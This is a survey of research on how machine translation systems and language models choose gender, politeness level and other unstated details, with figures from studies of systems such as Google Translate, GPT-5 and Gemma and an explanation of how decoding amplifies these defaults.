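GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) ÷ reference share

Suppose a system uses the masculine form for a carpenter in 80% of texts, and the reference share is 50% for each gender. The masculine score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the feminine score is −0.6. A score of 0 means the system's share matches the reference, and a score of 1 means the system uses the form twice as often as the reference.

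The score depends on which translations are included. A system that made every engineer masculine and every nurse feminine could score 0 on an equal mix of the two, just like a system that chose by coin toss. The researchers therefore also calculated scores by occupation, using an international classification with 436 detailed groups.

The researchers needed varied texts for each group, but a search of more than 250,000 real texts found examples for only 43 groups. They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 texts, including short stories, news reports and conversations. Specialists in gender studies, social policy and sociology checked these texts. Six systems then translated them into French and Greek, and a language model identified the gender that each translation gave to each occupation.

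The table converts the French scores into masculine shares, leaving out translations with no clear gender. The stereotype ratings come from a 1975 study.

| System | Masculine stereotype | Neutral | Feminine stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate (2025 study) | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B (2024) | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| NLLB-600M (2022) | 98% | 97% | 53.5% |
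| NLLB-1.3B (2022) | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |
| M2M100 (2021) | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71% |

The masculine default appears in the middle column, where systems used masculine forms almost as often for occupations with no strong stereotype as for stereotypically masculine ones. The sharp drop in the last column, for stereotypically feminine occupations, reflects stereotyping. Results for Greek were similar, although Google Translate used masculine forms for 73% of the texts about these occupations.

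The choices were also rigid. On average, a system used the same gender in more than 80% of the texts in 374 of the 436 groups, and in all of the texts in 293 groups. Changing the story or the type of text usually made little difference.

The automatic labelling deserves some caution. It was 98% accurate for French and 99% for Greek, but a language model had also generated the validation texts. Claude 3.5 wrote the source texts, did the labelling in that validation and was one of the translators under test. In GENDEROUS, GPT-4o's labels agreed almost perfectly with human ones for DeepL's Greek but hardly at all for Dutch, where GPT-4o labelled many neutral nouns as masculine. The gaps in the table are too large for a small labelling error to explain, but the method may not transfer easily to other languages.

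Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, look for the pattern within a single sentence instead. They argue that an unbiased model should be confident about gender when the source gives it and less confident when the source leaves it open. To test this, they had each model generate 128 random translations of a sentence and measured how mixed the results were. One of their measures is the entropy of the genders:

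H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of the split between masculine and feminine translations. An even split gives 1 bit, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and 128 translations with the same gender give 0. They compared the entropy for sentences with "he" or "she", where the gender is clear, with the entropy for the same sentences with "they", where it is ambiguous. They tested the older translation models OPUS-MT and M2M100 and the 2025 language model Tower+. High accuracy on the clear sentences did not come with appropriate uncertainty on the ambiguous ones, so a good score on a test like WinoMT is not evidence that a model makes balanced choices when the cue is missing.

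### Do the choices match who does the job?

The studies that checked mostly found that these systems choose feminine forms less often than women's share of jobs would explain. In the 2018 audit, women made up an average of 35.9% of workers per occupation, but "she" appeared in 11.8% of translations. Among translations with "he" or "she", the feminine share was 16.6%. In the 2021 Turkish study, no service's feminine share reached 6%, although women were 32% of the Turkish workforce and 47% of the American one.

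The labour market may still have some influence. Prates and colleagues reported no correlation between women's share of an occupation and the use of "she", but their results for broader job categories suggest a weak one. "She" was most common in healthcare support (25%), where 87% of workers were women, and least common in architecture and engineering (2.3%), where 16% were.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared six systems' French and Greek translations with labour survey data from France and Greece for 2011 to 2023. The systems used masculine forms 38% to 90% more often than expected from men's share of the jobs. Most of them used masculine forms for secretaries in over 80% of the French translations, though more than 90% of people in that occupation in France were women in 2023.

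The systems' choices matched the 1975 stereotype ratings slightly better than the employment data. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) had found something similar for Google Translate from Hungarian into English, using a Hungarian survey of which jobs people see as masculine or feminine. It found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

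It is less clear what a system should aim for. Prates and colleagues accept unequal shares as long as they don't exaggerate the real ones, while Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues report scores against both equal shares and employment data. Neither target minimises mistakes. Take an occupation that is 90% female, and suppose the people in the texts are typical of it:

- A system that always writes the feminine is right 90% of the time.
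- One that writes the feminine at random in 90% of cases is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).
- A coin toss is right 50% of the time.
- A masculine default is right 10% of the time.

Always choosing the majority gender for an occupation is the most accurate rule, but also the most stereotyped. In an occupation where most workers are women, it gives every man the wrong form. Employment data can therefore show that a masculine default is inaccurate, but not which form the system should use.

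### Models from 2025

Murillo and colleagues tested the most recent models in these comparisons in their March 2026 Basque study. Their Basque version of WinoMT has 1,827 sentences without gender cues. Fifteen systems translated these sentences into Spanish, and fourteen of the systems also translated them into French. The researchers compared the results with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service.

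All the systems favoured masculine forms in both languages. The worst case was "housekeeper", where about 85% of Spanish translations used masculine forms (a masculine GRAPE score of 23.4), although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are women. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp were among the three systems furthest from the real share for this occupation, and GPT-5 was among the three closest. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several models consistently made feminine.

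The study also measured whether occupations with more women got more feminine translations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| System | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B (2022) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5 did best for Spanish, narrowly ahead of a translation model from 2022, which did slightly better than GPT-5 for French. A system can also show a moderate correlation while strongly defaulting to masculine forms. For example, a system that wrote feminine forms for 30% of nurses and 2% of engineers would rank the two occupations correctly but still underrepresent women in both.

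So the masculine default persisted in leading models from 2025, at least in translations from Basque. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek with its reasoning mode off, and more reasoning might change the results. As of December 2026, newer models have replaced all three language models. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about more recent models. It describes University of Washington research in which six leading models wrote children's stories about animals. This is original writing rather than translation, but here too a model often has to supply a gender that nobody specified.

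## Which level of politeness do systems choose?

In German, "Are you tired?" is *Bist du müde?* to a friend and *Sind Sie müde?* to a stranger. The psychologist Roger Brown and the literary scholar Albert Gilman analysed this T–V distinction in their 1960 essay *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*.

Brown and Gilman explained the choice between familiar and polite pronouns, such as German *du* and *Sie*, by two kinds of relationship. Power makes address unequal, as when a teacher calls a young pupil *du* and the pupil answers with *Sie*. Solidarity makes it mutual, so close friends exchange *du* and strangers exchange *Sie*. The two can conflict, for example when an employee becomes friends with the boss. They argued that solidarity had come to outweigh power in much of Europe.

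English "you" doesn't show how familiar the speaker is with the listener, but a French translation has to use either the informal *tu* or the formal *vous* when addressing one person. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) includes the sentence "I am glad that you agree", which a note in the test data describes as a sarcastic message between two female friends. Given only the sentence, Google's Gemma-3-27B (2025) wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*. The brackets leave the speaker's gender open, but the model used *vous* without offering *tu*, the correct form for a friend.

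### Languages that mark politeness in the verb

In Japanese and Korean, the choice arises even when nobody says "you", because verb endings show how polite the speaker is being to the listener. Japanese has plain *taberu* and polite *tabemasu* for "eat". Traditional Korean grammar has six speech levels, of which Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, a study of in-car assistants, describe the three most common:

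| Level | "Eat" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* (formal polite) | *meokseumnida* | First meetings, formal reports, safety alerts |
| *Haeyo* (informal polite) | *meogeoyo* | Everyday polite conversation |
| *Hae* (casual) | *meogeo* | Close friends and family |

Korean can also show respect for the person being discussed. IWSLT's *Formality track* (2023), a translation competition at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation, includes the question "Did your mom know you were throwing the party?" The familiar Korean version ends in *asyeo* and the polite one in *aseyo*. Both are respectful forms of "know" because the subject is the listener's mother. The ending and the word for "you" depend on who the listener is.

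### What systems choose without instructions

In *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, Garcia and Firat (2022) used Google Translate to translate 100 English news sentences containing "you". (They date an example to Tuesday 1 February 2021, but that day was a Monday, so the year was probably 2022.) Native speakers scored each translation 1 if it used the polite pronoun, −1 if it used the familiar one, and 0 if it used neither. The last column shows how many polite translations are possible for each total score.

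| Target language | Total score | Possible number of polite translations |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 93 | 93–96 |
| German | 40 | 40–70 |
| Turkish | 23 | 23–61 |
| French | −6 | 0–47 |
| Spanish | −34 | 0–33 |

Google Translate almost always used polite forms in Telugu and tended to use familiar forms in Spanish. The French results are harder to interpret because *vous* is also the plural "you".

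Merx and colleagues provide more recent figures, from Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model English sentences from online chats, phone calls and call centres, with no instructions about politeness. The table shows what share of the translations were polite, counting only those in which a scoring program found a polite or familiar form.

| Target language | Chats | Phone calls | Call centres |
|---|---|---|---|
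| Hindi | 68.2% | 51.8% | 95.0% |
| French | 65.8% | 59.7% | 95.3% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 26.7% | 69.9% |
| German | 10.6% | 9.9% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 6.2% | 56.3% |
| Italian | 1.4% | 3.9% | 29.4% |
| Dutch | 0.0% | 4.3% | 29.4% |

The default depends as much on the kind of text as on the language. Translations into German were mostly familiar in chats but mostly polite in call-centre conversations. The model was presumably responding to the vocabulary of customer service, much as other systems respond to the word "nurse" when they choose a gender. The guess is more reasonable here, since companies often address their customers politely.

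A description of the situation can change the result in one language and not in another. When Merx and colleagues told Gemma that two people had just met on a public discussion forum, it used polite forms in 89.8% of the Hindi translations and 72.3% of the Japanese ones, but only 7.4% of the German and 2.1% of the Spanish. They had meant this scenario to call for polite language in every language, and they concluded that the model had learned different customs for addressing strangers online. That is plausible, but they did not separately check what speakers of each language would write.

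Gemma-3-27B is a mid-sized open model, and stronger models may have different defaults. The baseline systems that IWSLT published for its 2023 competition don't show what other systems choose by default, because the organisers set each one to produce a particular level of politeness.

### How researchers measure politeness

The Gemma percentages come from a method called matched accuracy. Each test sentence has a polite and a familiar reference translation, in which annotators have marked the words that show the level of politeness, such as *Sie* and *du*. A program looks for those words in the system's output.

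The program can score only translations that contain one of the marked words, and it excludes the rest. In one part of the study, it could score 81% of the Dutch translations but only 39% of the Japanese ones, so the Japanese figures may not represent the Japanese output as a whole. A system could also get a high score by avoiding a choice in the difficult sentences.

Another method is to train a classifier to recognise polite and familiar language without reference translations. IWSLT used both methods, and they gave very different results for Korean. When one baseline system was required to produce polite Korean, its success rate was 28.5% by matched accuracy and 54.6% by the classifier. For polite Vietnamese, the same system's rates were 99.4% and 99.2%.

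Language models can also judge politeness levels, but they often confuse neighbouring ones. Jeong and colleagues compared eight models' judgments of Korean with those of human annotators. Average agreement was 81% for casual *hae*, 71% for *haeyo* and only 56% for *hapsyo*. The models had trouble distinguishing the last two, which are both polite. Eleven models also confused them when asked to write at a set level.

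The researchers then added a simple check of each sentence's last syllable. A *haeyo* sentence normally ends in *-yo*, while a *hapsyo* sentence ends in *-da*, *-kka* or *-o*. The table shows the three judges they chose for their final evaluation.

| Judge (2025) | *Haeyo*: model alone | *Haeyo*: with check | *Hapsyo*: model alone | *Hapsyo*: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 93% | 48% | 100% |
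| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 93% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84% | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The perfect scores cover only 54 *hapsyo* examples. The researchers also designed the check after seeing the judges' errors on the same collection, so it may do worse on new text. Even so, a rule about one syllable fixed most of the language models' errors.

General ratings of translation quality can miss politeness. Merx and colleagues asked native speakers of five languages to rate translations separately for meaning and for how well they suited their purpose. The two scores usually agreed, but differed by more than 20 points out of 100 for 12% of all translations and 21.4% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

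### Switching between *tu* and *vous*

A system can also switch between levels of politeness within a conversation. Two friends may accept either *tu* or *vous* from a translator, but it's confusing if the pronoun keeps changing. This inconsistency is a separate fault from a poor default, and tests on isolated sentences can't detect it.

*DiaBLa* (Bawden, Rosset and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 written conversations between English and French speakers who each used their own language. The participants played roles such as two old friends in a retirement home, or a boss and an employee stuck in a lift. A baseline system translated some of the conversations, taking each sentence alone, and a second system, which also received the previous sentence, translated the rest.

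The researchers looked at French translations containing *tu* or *vous* where the previous sentence also contained one of them:

| Previous → current | Baseline | With previous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *tu* → *tu* | 49 | 55 |
| *vous* → *vous* | 27 | 28 |
| *tu* → *vous* | 31 | 23 |
| *vous* → *tu* | 27 | 22 |
| Changed | 58 of 134 (43%) | 45 of 128 (35%) |

If the baseline had chosen each pronoun independently of the previous one, but in the same overall proportions, we would expect about 65 changes. It made 58, so it was only slightly more consistent than chance. The system with context made 45, compared with an expected 61. Seeing one earlier sentence seems to have helped, but the pronoun still changed in over a third of cases.

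Some changes may have been correct, since a boss and an employee might address each other differently. But Bawden and colleagues expected both speakers to use the same pronoun in most of the scenarios, and French participants complained about the inconsistency more than about almost anything else. The counts are too small to show a statistically significant difference between the two systems. Both systems are old, and newer ones can read much more than one previous sentence. The next section covers tests of whether this extra context helps with Russian forms of address.

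### Respect for the person under discussion

Hindi and Bengali also require a choice between levels of respect when referring to someone in the third person. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" can be *ve chikitsak hain*, which is respectful, or *vaha chikitsak hai*, which is not. Neither Hindi sentence shows the doctor's gender, but both indicate a level of respect, which the English does not.

In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first examined over 10,000 Wikipedia biographies each in Hindi and Bengali. They found respectful forms in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. Their ratios imply that Hindi articles used these forms for about 82% of men and 68% of women. The gap was smaller in Bengali, where articles used them for about 88% of men and 85% of women.

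The researchers then asked six language models to write paragraphs about people with given attributes, such as age, gender and fame. Each model wrote some paragraphs directly in Hindi or Bengali, and wrote others in English and then translated them. The table shows how often the models used respectful forms for named people.

| Model | Hindi: written directly | Hindi: translated | Bengali: written directly | Bengali: translated |
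|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 79.8% | 37.9% | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-7B (2024) | 72.9% | 49.9% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 17.9% | 28.8% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 92.9% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Krutrim-2 (2025) | 70.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 53.3% |

In each language, five of the six models used less respectful language when translating than when writing directly. For invented characters, four models did. The English paragraphs had no grammatical marking of respect to carry over, which may explain part of the drop.

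The person's attributes made a large difference to the level of politeness. In a statistical model of the translations about named people, fame made respectful forms more likely for all six systems in both languages. Being under 18 made them less likely, again for all six. Infamy also made them less likely in Hindi for every system, and in Bengali for all but Gemma.

Gender had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o used respectful forms almost equally for men and women in its Hindi translations, and slightly more for women in Bengali. In Hindi, Mistral and Qwen clearly used them more for men, but the other three models used them more for women. Most of the models therefore did not reproduce the gap between men and women found on Hindi Wikipedia.

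Many Hindi speakers would also use plain forms for a child or a notorious criminal, so these choices aren't necessarily errors, but they add a judgment to the text. An English biography can describe a person's crimes in neutral grammar, while the verbs in its translation may repeatedly mark a lack of respect.

GPT-4o also labelled the text in this study. On samples of 100 Wikipedia articles per language, its labels matched those of native speakers 93% of the time for Hindi and 85% for Bengali, so small differences between the Bengali figures may only reflect labelling errors.

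### Does the default come from the training texts?

The usual explanation for a system's default is that it reflects the training texts. Film subtitles contain many conversations between friends and relatives, so a system trained on them should use *tu* more often, while one trained on parliamentary records should use *vous* more often. A direct test would train the same model on each kind of text and compare the results. None of these studies did that, but they allow some weaker checks.

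Both DiaBLa systems were trained on about 24 million subtitle sentences. In the counts above, the baseline used *tu* in 57% of its translations and the other system in 60%. This preference for *tu* fits the explanation, but it is modest, and some of the roles called for *vous* anyway.

Gemma mostly used the familiar pronoun in German chats and mostly the polite one in German call centres, which doesn't fit the idea that it inherited a single default from its training data as a whole. A more plausible explanation is that it learned from its training texts which topics go with which pronoun. This also matches how these systems assign probabilities to translations.

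Merx and colleagues suggest that language models tend to write formally because so much of their training text is formal. But in chats, Gemma used mostly familiar forms in five of the seven languages. The researchers also found that translations of social media posts and speech tended to be less suitable in languages with more polite defaults (correlations of −0.96 and −0.82). News showed almost no such relationship (−0.07). This is evidence that a polite default can make translations of informal text worse, but it doesn't show where the default came from.

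The models often departed from Wikipedia, a common source of training text, although Mukherjee and colleagues had expected them to follow it. For example, Hindi Wikipedia used respectful forms less often for foreigners than for Indians, but five of the six models used them slightly more often for foreigners when translating into Hindi. Other training texts could still have influenced the models. But training data can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o used respectful forms in 85.3% of the Bengali paragraphs it wrote directly and 48.8% of those it translated, with the same training in both cases.

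## What other choices do systems make without telling the reader?

Gender and politeness are the best-studied silent choices, but there are many others, including these seven:

| Missing detail | Source | Possible translations |
|---|---|---|
| How many people "you" means | "We'll call you." | German: *Wir rufen dich an* (one friend), *Wir rufen euch an* (several friends), *Wir rufen Sie an* (polite, any number) |
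| Whether "we" includes the listener | "We won." | Malay: *Kita menang* (you too), *Kami menang* (not you) |
| An omitted subject | Japanese: *Ashita kimasu* ("come tomorrow") | "I'm coming tomorrow", "She's coming tomorrow", "They're coming tomorrow" and others |
| Side of the family | "my uncle" | Hindi: *chacha* (father's younger brother), *phupha* (father's sister's husband), *mausa* (mother's sister's husband) and others |
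| Tense and definiteness | Chinese: *Lǐ Míng xiǎng mǎi shū* ("Li Ming want buy book") | "Li Ming wants to buy a book", "Li Ming wanted to buy the books" and others |
| Which of several words fits | "I like dates." | Farsi: *khorma* (ripe and dried), *rotab* (fresh and soft), *kharak* (unripe) |
| Regional variety | "The bus is late." | Portuguese: *O autocarro está atrasado* (Portugal), *O ônibus está atrasado* (Brazil) |

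The Chinese sentence can be translated into English in eight ways, because the verb can be "wants" or "wanted" and the object can be "a book", "books", "the book" or "the books". Context would make some of them unlikely.

### "We", missing owners and older sisters

In *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, Cysouw looked at 200 languages and found 63 with one word for "we" that includes the listener and another that excludes them. Five more have a word for the "we" that includes the listener and use their word for "I" when the listener is excluded. No European language makes the distinction, but Malay, Javanese, Tamil, Telugu and northern varieties of Chinese do.

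Even the full text may not show whether "we" includes the person addressed. In Matthew 11:3, messengers from John the Baptist ask Jesus whether he is the one who is to come, or whether "we" should expect someone else. According to TIPs' *inclusive vs. exclusive pronoun (Matt. 11:3)*, a note for Bible translators, two advisers recommended a "we" that includes Jesus. The translators into Tok Pisin, a creole of Papua New Guinea, and Huautla Mazatec, a language of Mexico, chose one that excludes him.

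Japanese often omits possessives as well as subjects. *Possessive Pronouns as Determiners in Japanese-to-English Machine Translation* describes an explicit rule that ALT-J/E, a system from the 1990s, used to fill some of these gaps. When the subject was a relative or a body part, the system generally wrote "my" in statements and "your" in questions and commands. A sentence meaning "head hurts" would become "My head hurts", and the same words as a question would become "Does your head hurt?" The rule was still a guess, but the developers could say exactly what the default was, whereas researchers have to infer a modern system's default from its output.

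A single kinship word can involve several choices. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), a test of kinship vocabulary, lists two Korean words for an older sister: *nuna* if the speaker is male and *eonni* if the speaker is female. A Korean translation of "my older sister" may therefore also indicate the speaker's gender.

Systems have confused older and younger siblings even when the source sentence made clear which was older. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) reports that machine translations of "My brother is three years younger than me" into Hungarian, Japanese and Mongolian all meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me". *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports the reverse error from Google Translate, which turned "My sister is ten years older than me" into Javanese for "My younger sibling is ten years older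 than me". The Javanese word *mbakyu*, meaning "elder sister", would have been correct.

### Do systems use the earlier sentences?

Sometimes the missing detail is in an earlier sentence. To find out how often this matters, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, trained a system on 6 million English–Russian sentence pairs from subtitles and had it translate each sentence alone. People then judged its translations of 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. In 7% of these pairs, each translation was good on its own but the two didn't fit together.

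The largest group of these mismatches (37%) involved words such as "I" and "you", whose meaning depends on the situation. Two thirds of that group were switches between familiar and polite address. Another 29% of the mismatches came from words that English omits. For instance, when "We all did" followed "you saw what happened", the system produced Russian meaning "We all wanted to", because Russian needs a full verb there and the system had no access to the earlier "saw".

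Voita and colleagues then built a contrastive test with 6,000 items. Each item has a short passage and two or more Russian translations that differ in one detail. The model assigns a probability to each version instead of writing its own translation, and it passes the item if the version that fits the earlier sentences gets the highest probability. In a politeness item, the earlier sentences might use familiar *ty*, while the last sentence has *ty* in one version and polite *vy* in the other. Each of these passages also appears with the politeness levels reversed, so a system that ignores context scores exactly 50%.

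| Test (English to Russian, 2019 models) | No context | Earlier sentences added to the input | Second model revises with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent *ty* or *vy* | 50.0% | 83.5% | 81.6% |
| Consistent spelling of a name | 45.9% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Right verb where English omits it | 28.4% | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| Right noun ending where English omits the verb | 53.0% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

These models are now outdated, but the results showed that ordinary quality scores could fail to reflect the problem at all. The system without context and the one with a revising model had almost the same BLEU score (32.40 and 32.38).

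The politeness test measures only consistency, so a system could get a perfect score and still address a stranger as a friend throughout a conversation. The researchers point out that neighbouring sentences often contain no words, such as "officer" or "honey", that would indicate the right form.

### Finding the sentences that need context

Sentences that need context are thinly scattered in ordinary text, so collecting them by hand is slow. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, located them by measuring how much context changes a model's probabilities. For each word of a human translation, they calculated:

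score = log [P(word | source, preceding words, context) ÷ P(word | source, preceding words)]

A word scores log 4 if context makes it four times as likely, and 0 if context doesn't affect it. The researchers examined the highest-scoring words in TED talks translated from English into 14 languages. These words fell into five groups: politeness, pronouns, omitted words, consistent vocabulary and verb forms.

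Earlier research had paid little attention to verb forms. In "They made his silly outfits", about the people who worked for Louis XIV, English "made" can describe either habitual or completed work. The Spanish translation uses *hacían*, which presents the work as habitual, where *hicieron* would present it as completed. Context often helped the researchers' smaller models with politeness and omitted words, but not with verb forms.

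In *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, Wicks and Post (2023) used grammatical rules to search film subtitles in seven languages paired with English. To find an "it" that should be feminine in German, their program looks for "it" matched with *sie*, traces "it" back to an earlier noun, and checks that the German noun is feminine. They reviewed 100 French examples of this kind and found that 92 were clearly correct.

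They also objected to contrastive tests, because recognising the better of two translations is easier than producing it. They had DeepL produce its own translations, with and without up to five preceding sentences as context, and counted a translation as correct if it contained the expected word form. The table averages their results over the seven languages.

| What DeepL had to choose (2023) | Sentence alone | With earlier sentences |
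|---|---|---|
| Gender of "it" | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| "She", "he" or "it" when translating into English | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| Form of "you" | 39.4% | 46.9% |
| Verb that English omits | 5.6% | 45.4% |

Context helped most with omitted verbs, since the full verb usually appears shortly before the omission. It helped least with "you", where accuracy rose by only 7.5 points. Film dialogue may never mention how two characters know each other, because the audience can see it. The "you" row covers both politeness and number (the German answers include *du*, *ihr* and *Sie*), so it doesn't show how often DeepL mistook a group for one person.

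DeepL missed the expected verb more than half the time, even with the earlier sentences available. The scoring is strict, though, and counts a good translation with a different verb as wrong.

### Choosing between words

In *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024), Barua, Subramanian and colleagues studied English words that have several counterparts in another language, as "date" does in Farsi. Three native speakers of each of nine languages saw only the English sentence and chose among the possible words. A majority picked the word used in the original translation for 59% of the Farsi sentences and 81% of the Latvian ones, with the other languages in between. The remaining sentences either lacked the information needed to choose or allowed more than one word.

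The test uses only sentences where most speakers agreed with the original word choice, so each sentence gives enough context to determine the right word. In "she brings me dried dates and tells me old stories", for example, "dried" shows that "dates" should be translated as *khorma*. GPT-4 (2023) chose the right word 67% to 85% of the time, depending on the language. The better of two dedicated translation systems, MADLAD-400 (2023) and NLLB-200 (2022), beat GPT-4 in Hindi and Telugu and roughly matched it in four other languages.

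Two small language models from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-1.1-7B, did worse in seven languages than a rule that always picked the most common word. They improved by up to 23 points when the researchers gave them GPT-4's descriptions of the difference between the words. This suggests that the small models mainly lacked knowledge of the distinctions, since they could often apply them when given an explanation.

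Sometimes only a picture shows which meaning is intended. In French, the mole in "We'll have to get rid of that mole" is a *grain de beauté* if it is on someone's skin and a *taupe* if it is an animal. For *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) collected 2,500 English captions with images for translation into Chinese. They kept a caption only if two language models both labelled it ambiguous without its image, and two native speakers checked all the reference translations. The table shows how often two open models resolved every marked ambiguity in a caption, as judged by a third model trained for the task.

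| Model (2026) | Correct image | No image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.5% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 44.5% | 36.2% | 34.4% |

The correct image raised scores by only about 8 points. The models translated more than a third of the captions correctly without an image, presumably because their usual reading happened to be the intended one. Images helped more when a whole sentence was ambiguous. One such caption says that a woman has "got a green thumb", and the picture shows her gardening. On these captions, Qwen's score rose from 35.6% without the image to 57.1% with it.

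Both models scored very low on a group called collective nouns, 12.5% for Qwen and 16.0% for Gemma. Some of these apparent failures may be cases where the model didn't add a detail that the writer had left out. In one example, a woman is holding an "object" that the image shows to be a paddle, and the expected translation is the Chinese word for "paddle". But Chinese has an ordinary word for "object", so a literal translation would be faithful to the caption.

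An image also can't show every fact about a relationship. A photograph of someone's uncle doesn't show whether he is on the mother's or the father's side. If that isn't in the document either, a Hindi translator has to ask.

### How much is known about current models

The best recent evidence is on word choice, though the VIDA results cover one language pair and two mid-sized open models. For kinship, *Recognized but Not Produced* tests 25 relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Each relationship has one or more expected terms, so the paper tests whether models can produce the right word for a known relationship, not what they write when the source just has "uncle".

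For most other choices, there are only isolated examples. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from the ancient Indian language Pali, includes a line that three published human translations render as a promise to tie "him" up. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also wrote "him", but Claude and Grok wrote "you", which changes who is being threatened. The example shows that recent models can still confuse the people in a passage, though one line can't establish an error rate.

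The evidence on regional variety is indirect. *FilBench* (2025), a test of language models on Philippine languages, found that models tended to give words shared by Cebuano and Tagalog their Tagalog meaning. For example, *aso* means "smoke" in Cebuano and "dog" in Tagalog. This happened in general multilingual models such as Qwen 2.5 7B and in models built for Southeast Asia, such as SEA-LION v3 70B. Tagalog has more written text than Cebuano, and a similar bias towards the variety with more text might favour Brazilian over European Portuguese, but FilBench did not test that.

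There is almost no evidence on how current models handle inclusive "we", omitted Japanese subjects, or tense and definiteness when translating from Chinese. The closest work on "we" is *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), which uses language models to help invent languages. One of its prompts asks for English sentences that illustrate the two meanings of "we". A model could write good examples of both and still pick the wrong pronoun when translating "We won" into Malay.

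## Why do systems settle on one form even when several are right?

Suppose a system's training data contains many sentences about doctors that don't indicate the doctor's gender, and 70% of the human translations use the masculine and 30% the feminine. Training pushes the model to give high probability to these translations. If it gives the masculine a probability of q, its average score on these examples is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log (1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. A well-trained model's probabilities therefore match the 70–30 split.

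The split disappears when the system has to output a single translation. If it always picks the most likely form, it writes the masculine every time, even if the masculine's share was only 70%. The same rule can produce stereotyped choices. If 60% of the nurses in the training translations are feminine, the system uses the feminine for every nurse. This would help explain the rigid choices that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found.

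Developers have an incentive to decode this way, because they usually judge a system by how well its output matches human reference translations. If the references have the same 70–30 split:

- Always writing the masculine matches the reference 70% of the time.
- Choosing at random in the same proportions matches it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09).

Random choice also preserves the split only if it follows the model's probabilities exactly. Developers can lower a setting called the temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, a 70–30 split in favor of the masculine becomes about 84–16, and as T approaches 0, the masculine's share approaches 100%.

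Researchers call this effect bias amplification, and it also occurs outside translation. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measured it in image labelling, where about two thirds of the object labels in one collection were more strongly associated with gender in the model's predictions than in its training data.

### How decoding changes the distribution

Most of the studies below compare two decoding methods. Beam search builds a translation from left to right, keeps a few of the most probable partial versions at each step, and returns the best complete one. Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities.

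In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) tested the amplification argument. They chose ten words in the training translations and replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes, in proportions they controlled. Then they trained a new model on the altered data. Sampling closely reproduced the proportions at every setting, but beam search overused the more common substitute.

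The same study shows why developers don't just switch to sampling, which gives more variety but also more bad translations. The researchers collected ten extra human translations for each of 500 sentences and compared them with 200 candidates each from sampling and beam search. For English to French, the sampled candidates resembled 7.4 of the ten human versions on average, and the beam search candidates only 5.0. But the average beam search candidate was much closer to its best human match, with a BLEU score of 56.4, compared with 39.1 for the average sample.

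Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that many known faults of translation models come from searching for the most likely output rather than from the models. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. Translations sampled from these systems resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search output resembled them less.

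They also found that the most likely translation may have very little probability. For news text translated between English and German, 1,000 samples covered only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. For more than half of the sentences, the beam search output was not among the samples.

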